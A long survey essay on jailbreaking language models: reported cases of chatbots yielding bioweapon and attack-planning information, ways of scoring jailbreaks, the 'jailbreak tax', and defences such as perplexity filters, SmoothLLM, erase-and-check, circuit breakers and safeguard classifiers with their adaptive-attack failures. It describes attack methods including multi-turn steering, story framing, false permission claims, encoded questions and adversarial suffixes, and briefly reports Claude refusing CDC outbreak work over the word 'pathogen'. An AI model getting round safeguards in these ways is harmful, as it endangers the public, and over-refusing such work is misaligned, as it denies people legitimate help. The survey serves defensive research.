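Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, using ordinary language to steer gradually around each model's restrictions. Constantin (2026) reports this in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, a July article based on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. The headline gives success rates as high as 88%. That figure means little without the list of requests, the number of attempts and the judging method, and "information about biological weapons" can cover anything from a textbook fact to a usable procedure.

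The same *Journal* investigation examined real users' questions. Digi.no's Norwegian summary, *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), says that hundreds of people had asked chatbots about making pathogens more dangerous, and that in several cases the models gave step-by-step instructions simple enough for an average secondary-school pupil. According to Constantin, biology experts judged some of ChatGPT's answers "dangerously accurate". One user asked how to make a poison, got a detailed answer and then expressed a wish to kill their parents.

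Most of these users may not have bypassed anything. If a model answers a plain question about a poison, its safety training has failed without a jailbreak, which is a different and arguably worse problem. The summary does describe one user who bypassed refusal in ordinary words, by asking for instructions for an incendiary weapon in the form of a bedtime story.

In July 2026 the security-testing company Mindgard used a series of complex instructions to jailbreak two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, which then explained how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations (Vallance, 2026, *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*). Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that once the jailbreak works, the model "will talk about any topic" and even offers suggestions unprompted. This is evidence that refusal can fail completely, but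 a model that answers readily can still be wrong. Moonshot began an internal review and said it was discussing the findings with Mindgard.

Some demonstrations use the word "jailbroken" for models whose refusal mechanism has been disabled rather than bypassed with a jailbreak. Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal in a similar way, by editing weights. In April 2026, researchers from a US Department of Homeland Security centre let members of Congress question such models, which the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) calls "abliterated". The researchers asked an abliterated model and an ordinary one to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. The ordinary model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions.

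The demonstration used no suffix, false story or long conversation, so it isn't evidence about how well ChatGPT or Claude resists attack. It does matter for the overall risk, because anyone who can run an edited model has no safeguards to get past and is limited only by what the model knows.

### Criminal cases

ABC News reports that authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. The man suspected of a deadly shooting at Florida State University allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT beforehand, and Florida's attorney general has expanded an investigation of OpenAI.

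The Florida suspect allegedly discussed an attack with a chatbot, but he is not alleged to have had to overcome a refusal first. Many questions involved in planning a crime are harmless on their own, and a chatbot may answer them for anyone. These cases belong in an account of misuse, but without the conversations there isn't enough evidence to count them as successful jailbreaks. The exposed prompt logs that Cisco Talos analysed are better evidence of bypassing, since they show attackers overcoming objections by falsely claiming to have permission.

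Other cases come from the companies' own monitoring. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). The company says it blocked this work, along with attempts at cyberattacks and surveillance (ABC7 Chicago, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026). It also disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help.

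A model may never refuse a scientist who asks a plausible research question, so these cases don't show that anyone used a jailbreak. They also cover only the misuse that the company's monitoring caught, and the company can't see what people do with open models on their own computers.

### How researchers score an answer

Many early studies relied on phrase matching, which counts a jailbreak as successful if the response contains no stock refusal phrase. By this measure, an empty answer, a change of subject and wrong instructions all count as successes. Phrase matching can also count a useful answer as a refusal because it contains an apology.

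*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a judge that scores replies by how much useful information they give about the forbidden request. To score high, a model must be both willing to answer and able to give useful information. The judge checks whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is.

One simple way to combine such ratings is to give a refusal 0 and score everything else from 0 to 1. If $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ are ratings for specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, the score is

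$$\text{score} = (1-r) \times \frac{(s-1)+(c-1)}{8}$$

One invented reply to the bomb request begins "Sure, here is how to build a bomb" and continues with advice to gather the right materials, put them together carefully and stay safe. Another begins "I'm sorry your last attempt failed" and then gives detailed instructions.

| Reply | Phrase matching | Specific | Convincing | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
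| Cheerful but empty | Success (1) | 1 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Apologetic but detailed | Failure (0) | 5 | 4 | 0.875 |

The two methods score each reply differently, but both give an average of 0.5, so a study that reported only the average would hide the difference.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* found that earlier automated judges rated jailbreaks as considerably more effective than human raters did, and that its own judge agreed with people better than several alternatives. Many older success rates are therefore too high, and a method can look impressive because it produces many replies of the first kind.

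*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared several judges and found that the choice of judge can still change a study's conclusions about jailbreak success. Much of the difference came from how the judges were designed, not only from which language model did the judging. StrongREJECT and JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller criteria and combines the scores, were among the best. HarmBench, a classifier trained on human labels, was also competitive. The paper recommends testing judges on more than one dataset and looking at the kinds of mistakes they make as well as their overall accuracy.

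Even a good graded judge can miss a factual error, because instructions with one wrong quantity can still be very specific and convincing. A judge model would need enough subject knowledge to catch the error, and Nikolić and colleagues point out that nobody has established that judge models have it. Using human judges instead helps only if they are experts.

### Whether a jailbreak makes answers worse

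Nikolić and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions about biology or mathematics, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and graded the answers. For most tests, they created the refusals with a system prompt or fine-tuning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's own safety training and rewrote school mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs and drug trafficking.

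They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the original model} - \text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{accuracy of the original model}}$$

The jailbroken model's accuracy is measured only on the questions it answered, so an attack that often fails to bypass refusal isn't mistaken for one that makes answers less accurate. If a model normally gets 90% of questions right and gets 45% right when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax is 50%, because the model has lost half its accuracy.

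The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, varied widely between attacks. In PAIR, a language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. On school mathematics, this attack made Meta's Llama 3.1 70B lose 91% of its accuracy. The model normally solved about 94% of these problems, so it must have been solving only about 8% under attack. A line in the system prompt telling the model to answer after all did not reduce accuracy. Fine-tuning away the refusals and filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced it only a little. So the model still had the knowledge, and the loss came from the method of attack.

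Attacks that worked more often didn't consistently lower accuracy by more or by less. On the bomb-and-drugs problems, PAIR and a related method got answers from Claude more than 99% of the time, which a phrase-matching judge would have scored as nearly perfect. But accuracy was as much as 26% lower than on the same kind of problems about unicorns and magic potions.

The jailbroken model's wrong answers could look plausible. In one problem about a smuggler's pay, it wrote out a detailed solution but gave a difference of 7 kilograms instead of 20, because it had split the shipments between pay rates for no reason. A marker with the answer key can spot this error immediately, but someone following instructions for a dangerous procedure has nothing to check them against.

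Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all lost similar amounts of accuracy when jailbroken, and Nikolić and colleagues concluded that greater capability doesn't reduce the loss. A year later Anthropic researchers reported nearly the opposite. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless multiple-choice science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed its maximum amount of reasoning.

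The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the attacks were different. Nineteen of Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks hid the question in a code. A weak model may fail to decode it, while a strong one decodes it and answers normally. In a check of three models' transcripts, decoding success was closely associated with accuracy. PAIR instead rewrites the question, which can remove details that even a better model can't restore. Nikolić and colleagues also tried a version that told the rewriting model to leave the question unchanged. Together, the results suggest that the accuracy loss from codes and elaborate disguises shrinks as models improve, and that the largest losses reported in 2025 were mostly due to clumsy attacks.

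Suffixes barely reduced any model's performance in the 2026 tests. This makes sense, since a suffix leaves the wording of the question intact. But Zhu and colleagues took their suffixes from an existing collection and asked questions that Claude would have answered anyway. Their result shows that adding some gibberish doesn't confuse the model. A suffix that stops a model from refusing may be more disruptive, because such suffixes worked by drawing attention away from the request in the small models that Ben-Tov and colleagues studied.

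The 7.7% figure calls for caution for other reasons too. For each jailbreak and set of questions, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, which an attacker without the right answers couldn't do. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also don't get past Anthropic's current safeguard classifiers. The paper's most worrying result is for one that does, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which evaded the classifiers for 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts and lowered accuracy by less than 5% on the three models they protect. It was the most effective attack against the classifiers and also one of those that reduced answer quality least.

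Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that need reasoning than on questions of fact. Averaged over all the models, performance fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard graduate-level science questions, and by 12.0% on a test of biology knowledge. In a preliminary experiment with a longer task that the model carried out as an agent, a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals lost 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small errors may build up from step to step, although they didn't test this. They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model worse when arguing that it is safe to release.

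### How much harm the answers add

Even a correct answer may add little if the attacker could have looked it up. GAO says the information in its attack plans wasn't new. The platforms instead saved time, putting the information together into viable plans within hours rather than the weeks or months it would otherwise take.

People who play down the danger tend to stress the first half of that finding, while people who play it up stress the second. Sceptics argue that libraries and search engines have no refusal training, so a jailbreak gives a determined person nothing essential. Nikolić and colleagues cite earlier researchers who point out that it is often unclear whether an internet search would have worked just as well.

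Someone who wants to make a plan from search results still has to find the relevant pages, notice where they contradict each other, understand them, and fit them to a particular place and date. A chatbot can do some of this in one conversation and explain whatever the user doesn't follow. GAO warns that generative AI lets malicious actors work faster and helps less-skilled people by filling gaps in their knowledge.

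I think the reply is more convincing when the obstacles are time and organisation, as in GAO's scenarios, which combined a method with a target and a schedule.

The case is weaker where the obstacle is practical skill or getting hold of materials, since a chatbot's explanation removes neither.

To measure the difference directly, researchers would give the same task to two groups, one with a jailbroken chatbot and one with only a search engine, and have experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. The method described in GAO's summary has no second group, so "weeks or months" is an informed judgement rather than a measured difference.

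Even a small drop in accuracy from a jailbreak could spoil a long procedure, because each step is another chance for an error. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps and a model has a 95% chance of getting each one right. It will get all 20 right about 36% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers the chance for each step by 7.7%, to about 88%, the model will get all 20 right only about 7% of the time. The example is crude, because benchmark questions aren't steps in a procedure and a user can ask the model to check its work. A skilled user would catch some of the mistakes, but a novice would be less able to spot them.

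Refusing to discuss public information can also hinder legitimate work. In 2026, researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, had trouble using Claude to trace a virus outbreak on a cruise ship. Digi.no reports that the model refused to answer questions containing the word "pathogen".

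## Which defences work against added suffixes?

A defence against jailbreaks has to stop attacks without blocking too many legitimate requests. Several defences that need little computation do this fairly well against the gibberish suffixes that GCG produces. They do much worse against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Most of the defences that outside researchers have tested with adaptive attacks lost nearly all of their originally reported protection.

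### Perplexity filters

Language models find GCG suffixes very improbable, so a filter can look for improbable text. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of each token was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold.

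Suppose a request has four tokens and an attacker adds four more. The probabilities here are invented:

| Text | Probability of each token | Perplexity alone | Perplexity after the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 | 3.2 | – |
| Gibberish suffix | 0.0001 for all four | 10,000 | 178 |
| Readable suffix | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 10 | 5.6 |

With a threshold of 50, the filter rejects the gibberish but accepts the readable suffix, because each word in that suffix is fairly likely given the words before it. A long message can also hide gibberish. If the same four gibberish tokens followed 60 tokens as ordinary as those in the request, the whole message would have a perplexity of only about 5. A filter can avoid this by checking short windows of text separately.

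Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both versions of the perplexity filter on five open models with about seven billion parameters each. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench. At most 1% of the prompts with GCG suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter, and none passed the windowed one.

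They then attacked their own filter by adding perplexity to GCG's loss to make the search find fluent suffixes. With enough weight on fluency, almost every suffix passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed a filter with ten-token windows, and the suffixes became worse at jailbreaking. Shorter suffixes of ten tokens did best, jailbreaking the model 52% of the time and passing the windowed filter 32% of the time.

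The filter passed this test because the search methods of 2023 couldn't satisfy two aims at once. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that newer attacks called AutoDAN get past perplexity filters by generating natural-looking text. Jailbreaks that people write, such as poems and false claims of permission, aren't gibberish either.

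The filter also blocks harmless prompts. The whole-prompt version wrongly flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed version 9%, rising to 15% when Vicuna computed the perplexity. Jain and colleagues consider this far too many to reject outright, and suggest sending flagged prompts to a second defence instead.

One defence is to have another model paraphrase the prompt, which usually removes the suffix. With ChatGPT as the paraphraser, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests without a suffix. On Alpaca it fell only from 96% to 88%, because Alpaca already answered 95% of harmful requests without a suffix. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 10% to 15%. An attacker with access to the paraphraser's weights can exploit a further weakness. Jain and colleagues found an input that made one paraphraser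 reproduce a ten-token adversarial string exactly.

### Random changes and a vote

GCG picks each token of a suffix for its effect in combination with the others. Changing one character can make the tokenizer split the text differently, so the model receives tokens that the search never tested. A few typos do much less harm to an ordinary request, because the model was trained on plenty of misspelled text and can still work out the meaning.

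SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on small character changes disrupting an adversarial suffix more than an ordinary request. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each, and gets a reply to every copy. A judge classifies each reply as jailbroken or not, and the software returns a reply that agrees with the majority. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt because the defence doesn't detect whether there is a suffix or where it is.

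If each altered copy gets a safe reply with probability $a$, the chance that a vote among $N$ copies comes out safe is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}a^{t}(1-a)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies and $a = 0.8$, this is 99.4%. With $a = 0.4$, it is 36.7%, which is worse than a single altered copy. Voting therefore helps only if random changes break the suffix more than half the time.

Randomly replacing characters in several copies of the prompt usually stops GCG. Without this defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama-2. With more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. With two copies and 10% of the characters replaced, they fell to 13.9% and 3.1%.

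Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM. GCG can't compute a gradient through random character changes, so they ran it on a differentiable approximation of SmoothLLM. The resulting suffixes were no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes, though the approximation may have been too inaccurate to produce better ones. SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR's reworded requests on Vicuna and GPT-4, because plain English doesn't depend on exact characters the way a GCG suffix does.

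The method has a mathematical guarantee that assumes every suffix is "$k$-unstable", meaning that it fails whenever at least $k$ of its characters change and works otherwise. Real suffixes don't have such a sharp limit. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces the assumption with a probability of failure based on how suffixes behave in tests. This is more realistic, but such a guarantee still doesn't cover an attacker who finds a suffix that withstands more changes than the tested ones.

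SmoothLLM multiplies the computation needed for each reply by the number of copies, and the typos make the model less accurate. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama-2's score fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed. Hughes and colleagues even used random typos as a jailbreak. The vote protects against an occasional harmful reply, but it fails when most copies of a request produce one.

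### Deleting tokens, with a guarantee

Erase-and-check, a defence by Kumar and colleagues, has a guarantee that holds however well the attacker chooses the suffix. It runs a safety filter, a program that labels text harmful or safe, on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, erase-and-check rejects the prompt.

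If a 15-token suffix follows "Tell me how to build a bomb" and $d = 20$, the plain request is left after 15 deletions. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the suffix can't stop the defence from rejecting the prompt. This works equally well for readable and gibberish suffixes, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The guarantee depends on the filter's accuracy, though. With Llama 2 as the filter, erase-and-check provably catches 92% of AdvBench's harmful requests, because Llama 2 detects 92% of them without a suffix. DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, caught all 120 test requests, but these came from the same collection as its training examples, so it may do worse on other requests. The guarantee also doesn't cover suffixes longer than $d$ tokens. Nor does it cover a request reworded as a poem, because deleting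 tokens can't turn the poem back into the plain request.

Every additional check gives the filter another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of doing so, 21 checks would wrongly reject about 2% of harmless prompts. In Kumar and colleagues' tests with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version wrongly rejected 3% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version 2%.

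Checking takes much longer if the attacker can put tokens anywhere in the prompt. The software has to try every starting point for a block of tokens in an unknown position, which took DistilBERT about 0.3 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens. If the tokens are scattered, it has to try every combination. A 30-token prompt has 768,212 versions with up to six tokens missing, and even with DistilBERT, checking for six scattered tokens took an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

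Kumar and colleagues offer faster versions without the guarantee. Checking a random 30% of the shortened prompts caught more than 90% of GCG attacks aimed at the filter, in under 0.03 seconds each. Erase-and-check is probably the most dependable defence here against plain suffixes of limited length, but those are a small part of what attackers can do.

### Adversarial training

A developer can also train the model itself to refuse despite a suffix. In adversarial training, a program attacks the current model, the developer trains the model to refuse the prompts that result, and the two steps repeat as the model changes. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, write the aim as

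$$\min_\theta\ \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}}$$

The first loss is low when the model refuses a harmful request with a suffix attached, and the second is low when it answers ordinary requests well.

The obstacle to training models against added suffixes is the computing needed to generate the attacks. In 2023, Jain and colleagues judged that running GCG throughout training would take too much, so they trained on jailbreaks written by people. This barely affected GCG, which still succeeded at least 95% of the time. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take more computing to find, so the computing required for training depends on how long the training suffixes need to be.

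Fu and colleagues' answer is that to defend against suffixes of length $M$, it is enough to train on suffixes whose length is proportional to $\sqrt{M}$. They prove this for a much simpler system than a chatbot, a one-layer "linear" transformer that reads $N$ examples of a straight-line relationship and predicts the next value. The attacker appends $M$ further examples and shifts each of them by a limited amount. After training against $M_{\text{train}}$ such examples, the error under an attack with $M_{\text{test}}$ is at most

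$$O(d) + O\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of values in each example and $O$ means "up to a constant factor". If the attacker makes the suffix four times as long, the top of the last fraction grows 16 times. Doubling the training length makes the bottom grow 16 times too, so the limit stays the same.

The proof also assumes that the suffix isn't much longer than the genuine examples, and that training starts from particular weights, runs indefinitely and minimises an upper limit on the true loss. It doesn't address refusal, so the evidence about chatbots has to come from experiments.

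Fu and colleagues trained five open models with seven or eight billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the attack success rate by at least 30% in every experiment, and took 13.8 hours for Vicuna, compared with 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes. For GCG attacks, the success rate correlated strongly with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the suffix lengths used in the attack and in training. This is limited evidence for the square root itself, because any formula that rises with the attack length and falls with the training length would probably correlate too.

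Protection against other attacks was uneven. Two other suffix methods almost stopped working, but for some other attacks the relationship with suffix length disappeared on certain models. Training on 20-token suffixes cut PAIR's success on Vicuna from 84% to 42%, while training on 50-token suffixes cut it only to 55%. The models learned more about resisting suffixes than about refusing harmful requests in ordinary language. Training a model to return to refusing after a harmful opening had a similar limit, and helped more against prefilling than against GCG.

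### Circuit breakers

Ben-Tov and colleagues damped the attention that a suffix attracts, which targets only one way of bypassing refusal. Circuit breakers are meant to work however the attacker bypasses it. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model writing bomb instructions must pass through similar internal states however the attacker got it to start, so they trained models to keep those states from leading to a useful answer.

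The training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, often with the requests removed so that they don't set off an ordinary refusal. The other contains normal conversations and, for some models, refusals worth keeping. If $h_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $h_{\text{new}}(x)$ are the activations for a text before and after training, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{old}}(x),\, h_{\text{new}}(x))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{normal}} = \lVert h_{\text{old}}(x) - h_{\text{new}}(x)\rVert$$

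Circuit breakers are trained with two losses. The first pushes the model's activations for harmful text to a right angle with the original activations. If the original activations were (3, 4), new ones of (4, −3) would bring this loss to 0. The second loss keeps the activations for normal text in place. A model with circuit breakers that starts on a harmful answer tends to stop or become incoherent.

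The table gives success rates in per cent. The adversarially trained version of Mistral is an earlier model, trained against GCG.

| Attack | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, adversarial training | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, ordinary | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
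| Altered input numbers | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |

Adversarial training worked slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack used in the training, but much worse against the other attacks. It also lowered Mistral's score on a ten-point conversation test by 1.6 points, while circuit breakers lowered it by less than 0.1.

The attack in the last row changes the numbers representing the input instead of choosing real tokens. A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the attack with a different optimiser and a more sensible starting text, and its success rate rose to over 50% on both models. When they also generated 20 replies per request and counted a request as a success if any reply succeeded, the rate reached 100%.

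This attack requires access to the model's weights, and Schwinn and Geisler call it unrealistically strong as a test for closed models. It shows that the original figure of about 10% measured a poorly tuned attack, but not that circuit breakers are worse than no defence, because it also succeeded every time on three ordinary models. Schwinn and Geisler add that other testers were already finding circuit breakers vulnerable to human-written jailbreaks, which don't require the weights.

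### The Attacker Moves Second

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero.

The attacks were of four kinds, three of them automated. All four work by repeatedly proposing prompts, scoring the results and keeping the best.

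- The gradient attack was GCG itself, which they used only on one defence. They consider gradient methods for text still unreliable.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model without safety training wrote the prompts. It read how the defence worked, saw the target's replies, and had its weights updated towards whatever scored well.
- In the search attack, a language model rewrote the most promising earlier prompts, with up to 800 queries for each task.
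- The human attack was an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Two of the 12 defences are mainly against jailbreaks, and the other ten are against prompt injection. The table gives success rates in per cent against the best automated adaptive attack and, where Nasr and colleagues measured them on the same model, against fixed attacks. Most of the prompt-injection results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

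| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Adds a computer-optimised protective prompt | – | 98 |
| Circuit breakers (jailbreaks) | Disrupts harmful internal states | – | 100 |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28 | 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21 | 95 |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | – | 100 |
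| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 5 | 96 |
| Protect AI | Filters inputs | 15 | 90 |
| PromptGuard | Filters inputs | 26 | 94 |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs | 0 | 71 |
| Model Armor | Filters inputs | 28 | 90 |
| MELON (on Llama-3.3 70B) | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 23 | 95 |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the model can still repeat a secret word | – | Bypassed in every case |

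The reinforcement learning attack broke circuit breakers with ordinary text, which confirms that attackers can defeat them without altering a model's internal numbers. Against RPO, GCG succeeded 96% of the time, almost as often as reinforcement learning. Many of the successful prompts were readable and plausible, such as a cover story or a claim that company policy requires some extra step, so a defence built to detect gibberish would miss them.

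The contest participants broke every challenge. On the 29 tasks that both people and the search attack attempted, people as a group succeeded on all 29, and the search attack succeeded on 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. Most single attempts failed, though. With MELON in place, for instance, between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions worked, depending on the model.

The search attack's success also depended heavily on the model behind the defence. On GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting, compared with 99% on Gemini. Nasr and colleagues think a larger search would close much of that gap, but they didn't run one. Three of the four filters are small open classifiers, so the results don't establish how well the safeguard classifiers on leading commercial chatbots would work.

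Some defences were weak and also stopped the model from completing ordinary tasks. Gemini completed 74% of these tasks with no defence, but only 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard. PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other filters, which may be partly because it blocked so much.

### Why fixed tests mislead

A fixed test set contains jailbreaks that worked on some earlier model. A developer can train on those prompts, or similar ones, and cut their success rate to near zero without making new attacks any harder to find. An attacker facing the defence will discard the prompts it blocks and look for others, and needs only one that works.

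The fixed prompt-injection attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, while the search attack succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who tested a useless filter on that model with the fixed attack would therefore get a perfect score.

Running an old algorithm such as GCG afresh tests a defence better than reusing old strings, but the results can still mislead if the attack isn't adapted to the defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) re-examined a detector that uses a model's activations to identify jailbreaks. Adaptive versions of GCG had a reported success rate of 0% against it. Standard GCG also failed to evade the detector, but an attack designed specifically for it succeeded.

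Researchers disagree about how strong an attacker a test should assume. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that attacks on text take so much computation that a defence is worth having if it greatly increases the amount needed, and that real attackers often can't see the details of the system. Nasr and colleagues reply that a defence which fails after a day on rented hardware isn't secure in the way that encryption is. Both groups agree that simple filters still stop careless attackers. I think a simple filter is worth installing, but its developer shouldn't claim that it provides security like that of encryption.

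A test can expose a weak defence without adapting the attack to it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested defences that process the input, using only readable jailbreaks already in public circulation. Failure against these counts against a defence however well it might resist a tailored attack, but passing is little evidence that it would stop a determined attacker.

### Defences tested adaptively in 2026

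More developers now attack their own defences before publishing. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker from scratch against each defended model, to avoid judging a defence by prompts that suited a different model. The researchers train the attacker on 15 harmful requests and test it on 85 others, which separates attacks that work generally from ones that fit a few requests.

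SALO, a detector that follows signs of refusal through a model's activations, did well in its developers' own test. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) reports that when GCG searched for suffixes that would lower the detector's score, SALO still caught 84.3% of them and only 7% of attacks succeeded. Some of the suffixes that escaped detection had ruined the request, including one that turned a question about manipulating markets into nonsense about a programming tool. The paper concludes that an attacker can't suppress the refusal signal without erasing the harmful meaning.

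The test does not support so strong a conclusion. The search prioritised evasion over getting a harmful answer, which partly explains its low success rate. It was also a gradient search, the kind that Nasr and colleagues found least reliable. Requests reworded by language models or people might succeed more often, as they did against other defences.

Combining defences helps, but less than tests with fixed attacks suggest. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested protection on both the input and the output of a Qwen model. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests succeeded under each attack.

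| Attacker | No defence | Layered defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 33 | 11 |
| Adaptive, without seeing replies | 70 | 41 |
| Adaptive, seeing replies | 72 | 48 |

The layered defence cut the success of fixed attacks by two-thirds but the success of the strongest attacker by only one-third. Hiding the replies from attackers made surprisingly little difference, so a provider can't expect much protection from limiting feedback.

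Layering defences works best when they fail on different requests, but here 73% of the requests that got past Spotlighting also got past a self-reminder, an added instruction telling the model to behave responsibly. The layered defence also had the worst trade-off of the three between blocking attacks and refusing harmless requests. For each additional percentage point of harmless requests wrongly refused, attack success fell by 11.7 points with the self-reminder, 6.3 with Spotlighting and only 2.9 with the layered defence.

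## How hard are the best-guarded systems to jailbreak now?

Companies that host their own models can run larger and better-trained filters than the small open ones that Nasr and colleagues broke. Jailbreaking the best-guarded systems now takes experts hours instead of minutes, at least for requests about biological weapons. But professional testers still succeed, and some well-known chatbots remain easy to break.

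### How a safeguard classifier learns what to block

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two classifiers for Anthropic's Claude, one to check what the user sends and one to check what the model writes. They began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For chemical weapons, blocked topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while allowed topics include school chemistry and common medicines.

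A model without refusal training then wrote requests of every kind on the list, with harmful and harmless answers. Software produced more examples by translating and rewording these and applying known jailbreaks to them, and a model wrote new attacks. The training data therefore covers many of the disguises that ordinary safety training leaves out, a gap that Wei and colleagues described. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can add it to the list and generate more examples.

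The output classifier has to work while the reply is still appearing on the user's screen, so it gives a new score after every token. Let $y$ be 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let $p_t$ be the classifier's estimate after $t$ tokens. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \sum_{t}\big[-y\log p_t - (1-y)\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

The first term keeps the classifier good at predicting ordinary text. The terms in the sum are small when the estimates are close to the right label, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful reply as early as it can. If the threshold is 0.5 and the score rises from 0.02 to 0.1 to 0.7, the software cuts the reply off at the third score, even if an adversarial suffix got the chat model to start writing it.

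### The first bounty

Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because an untrained person needs help at nearly every step of a complicated process and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

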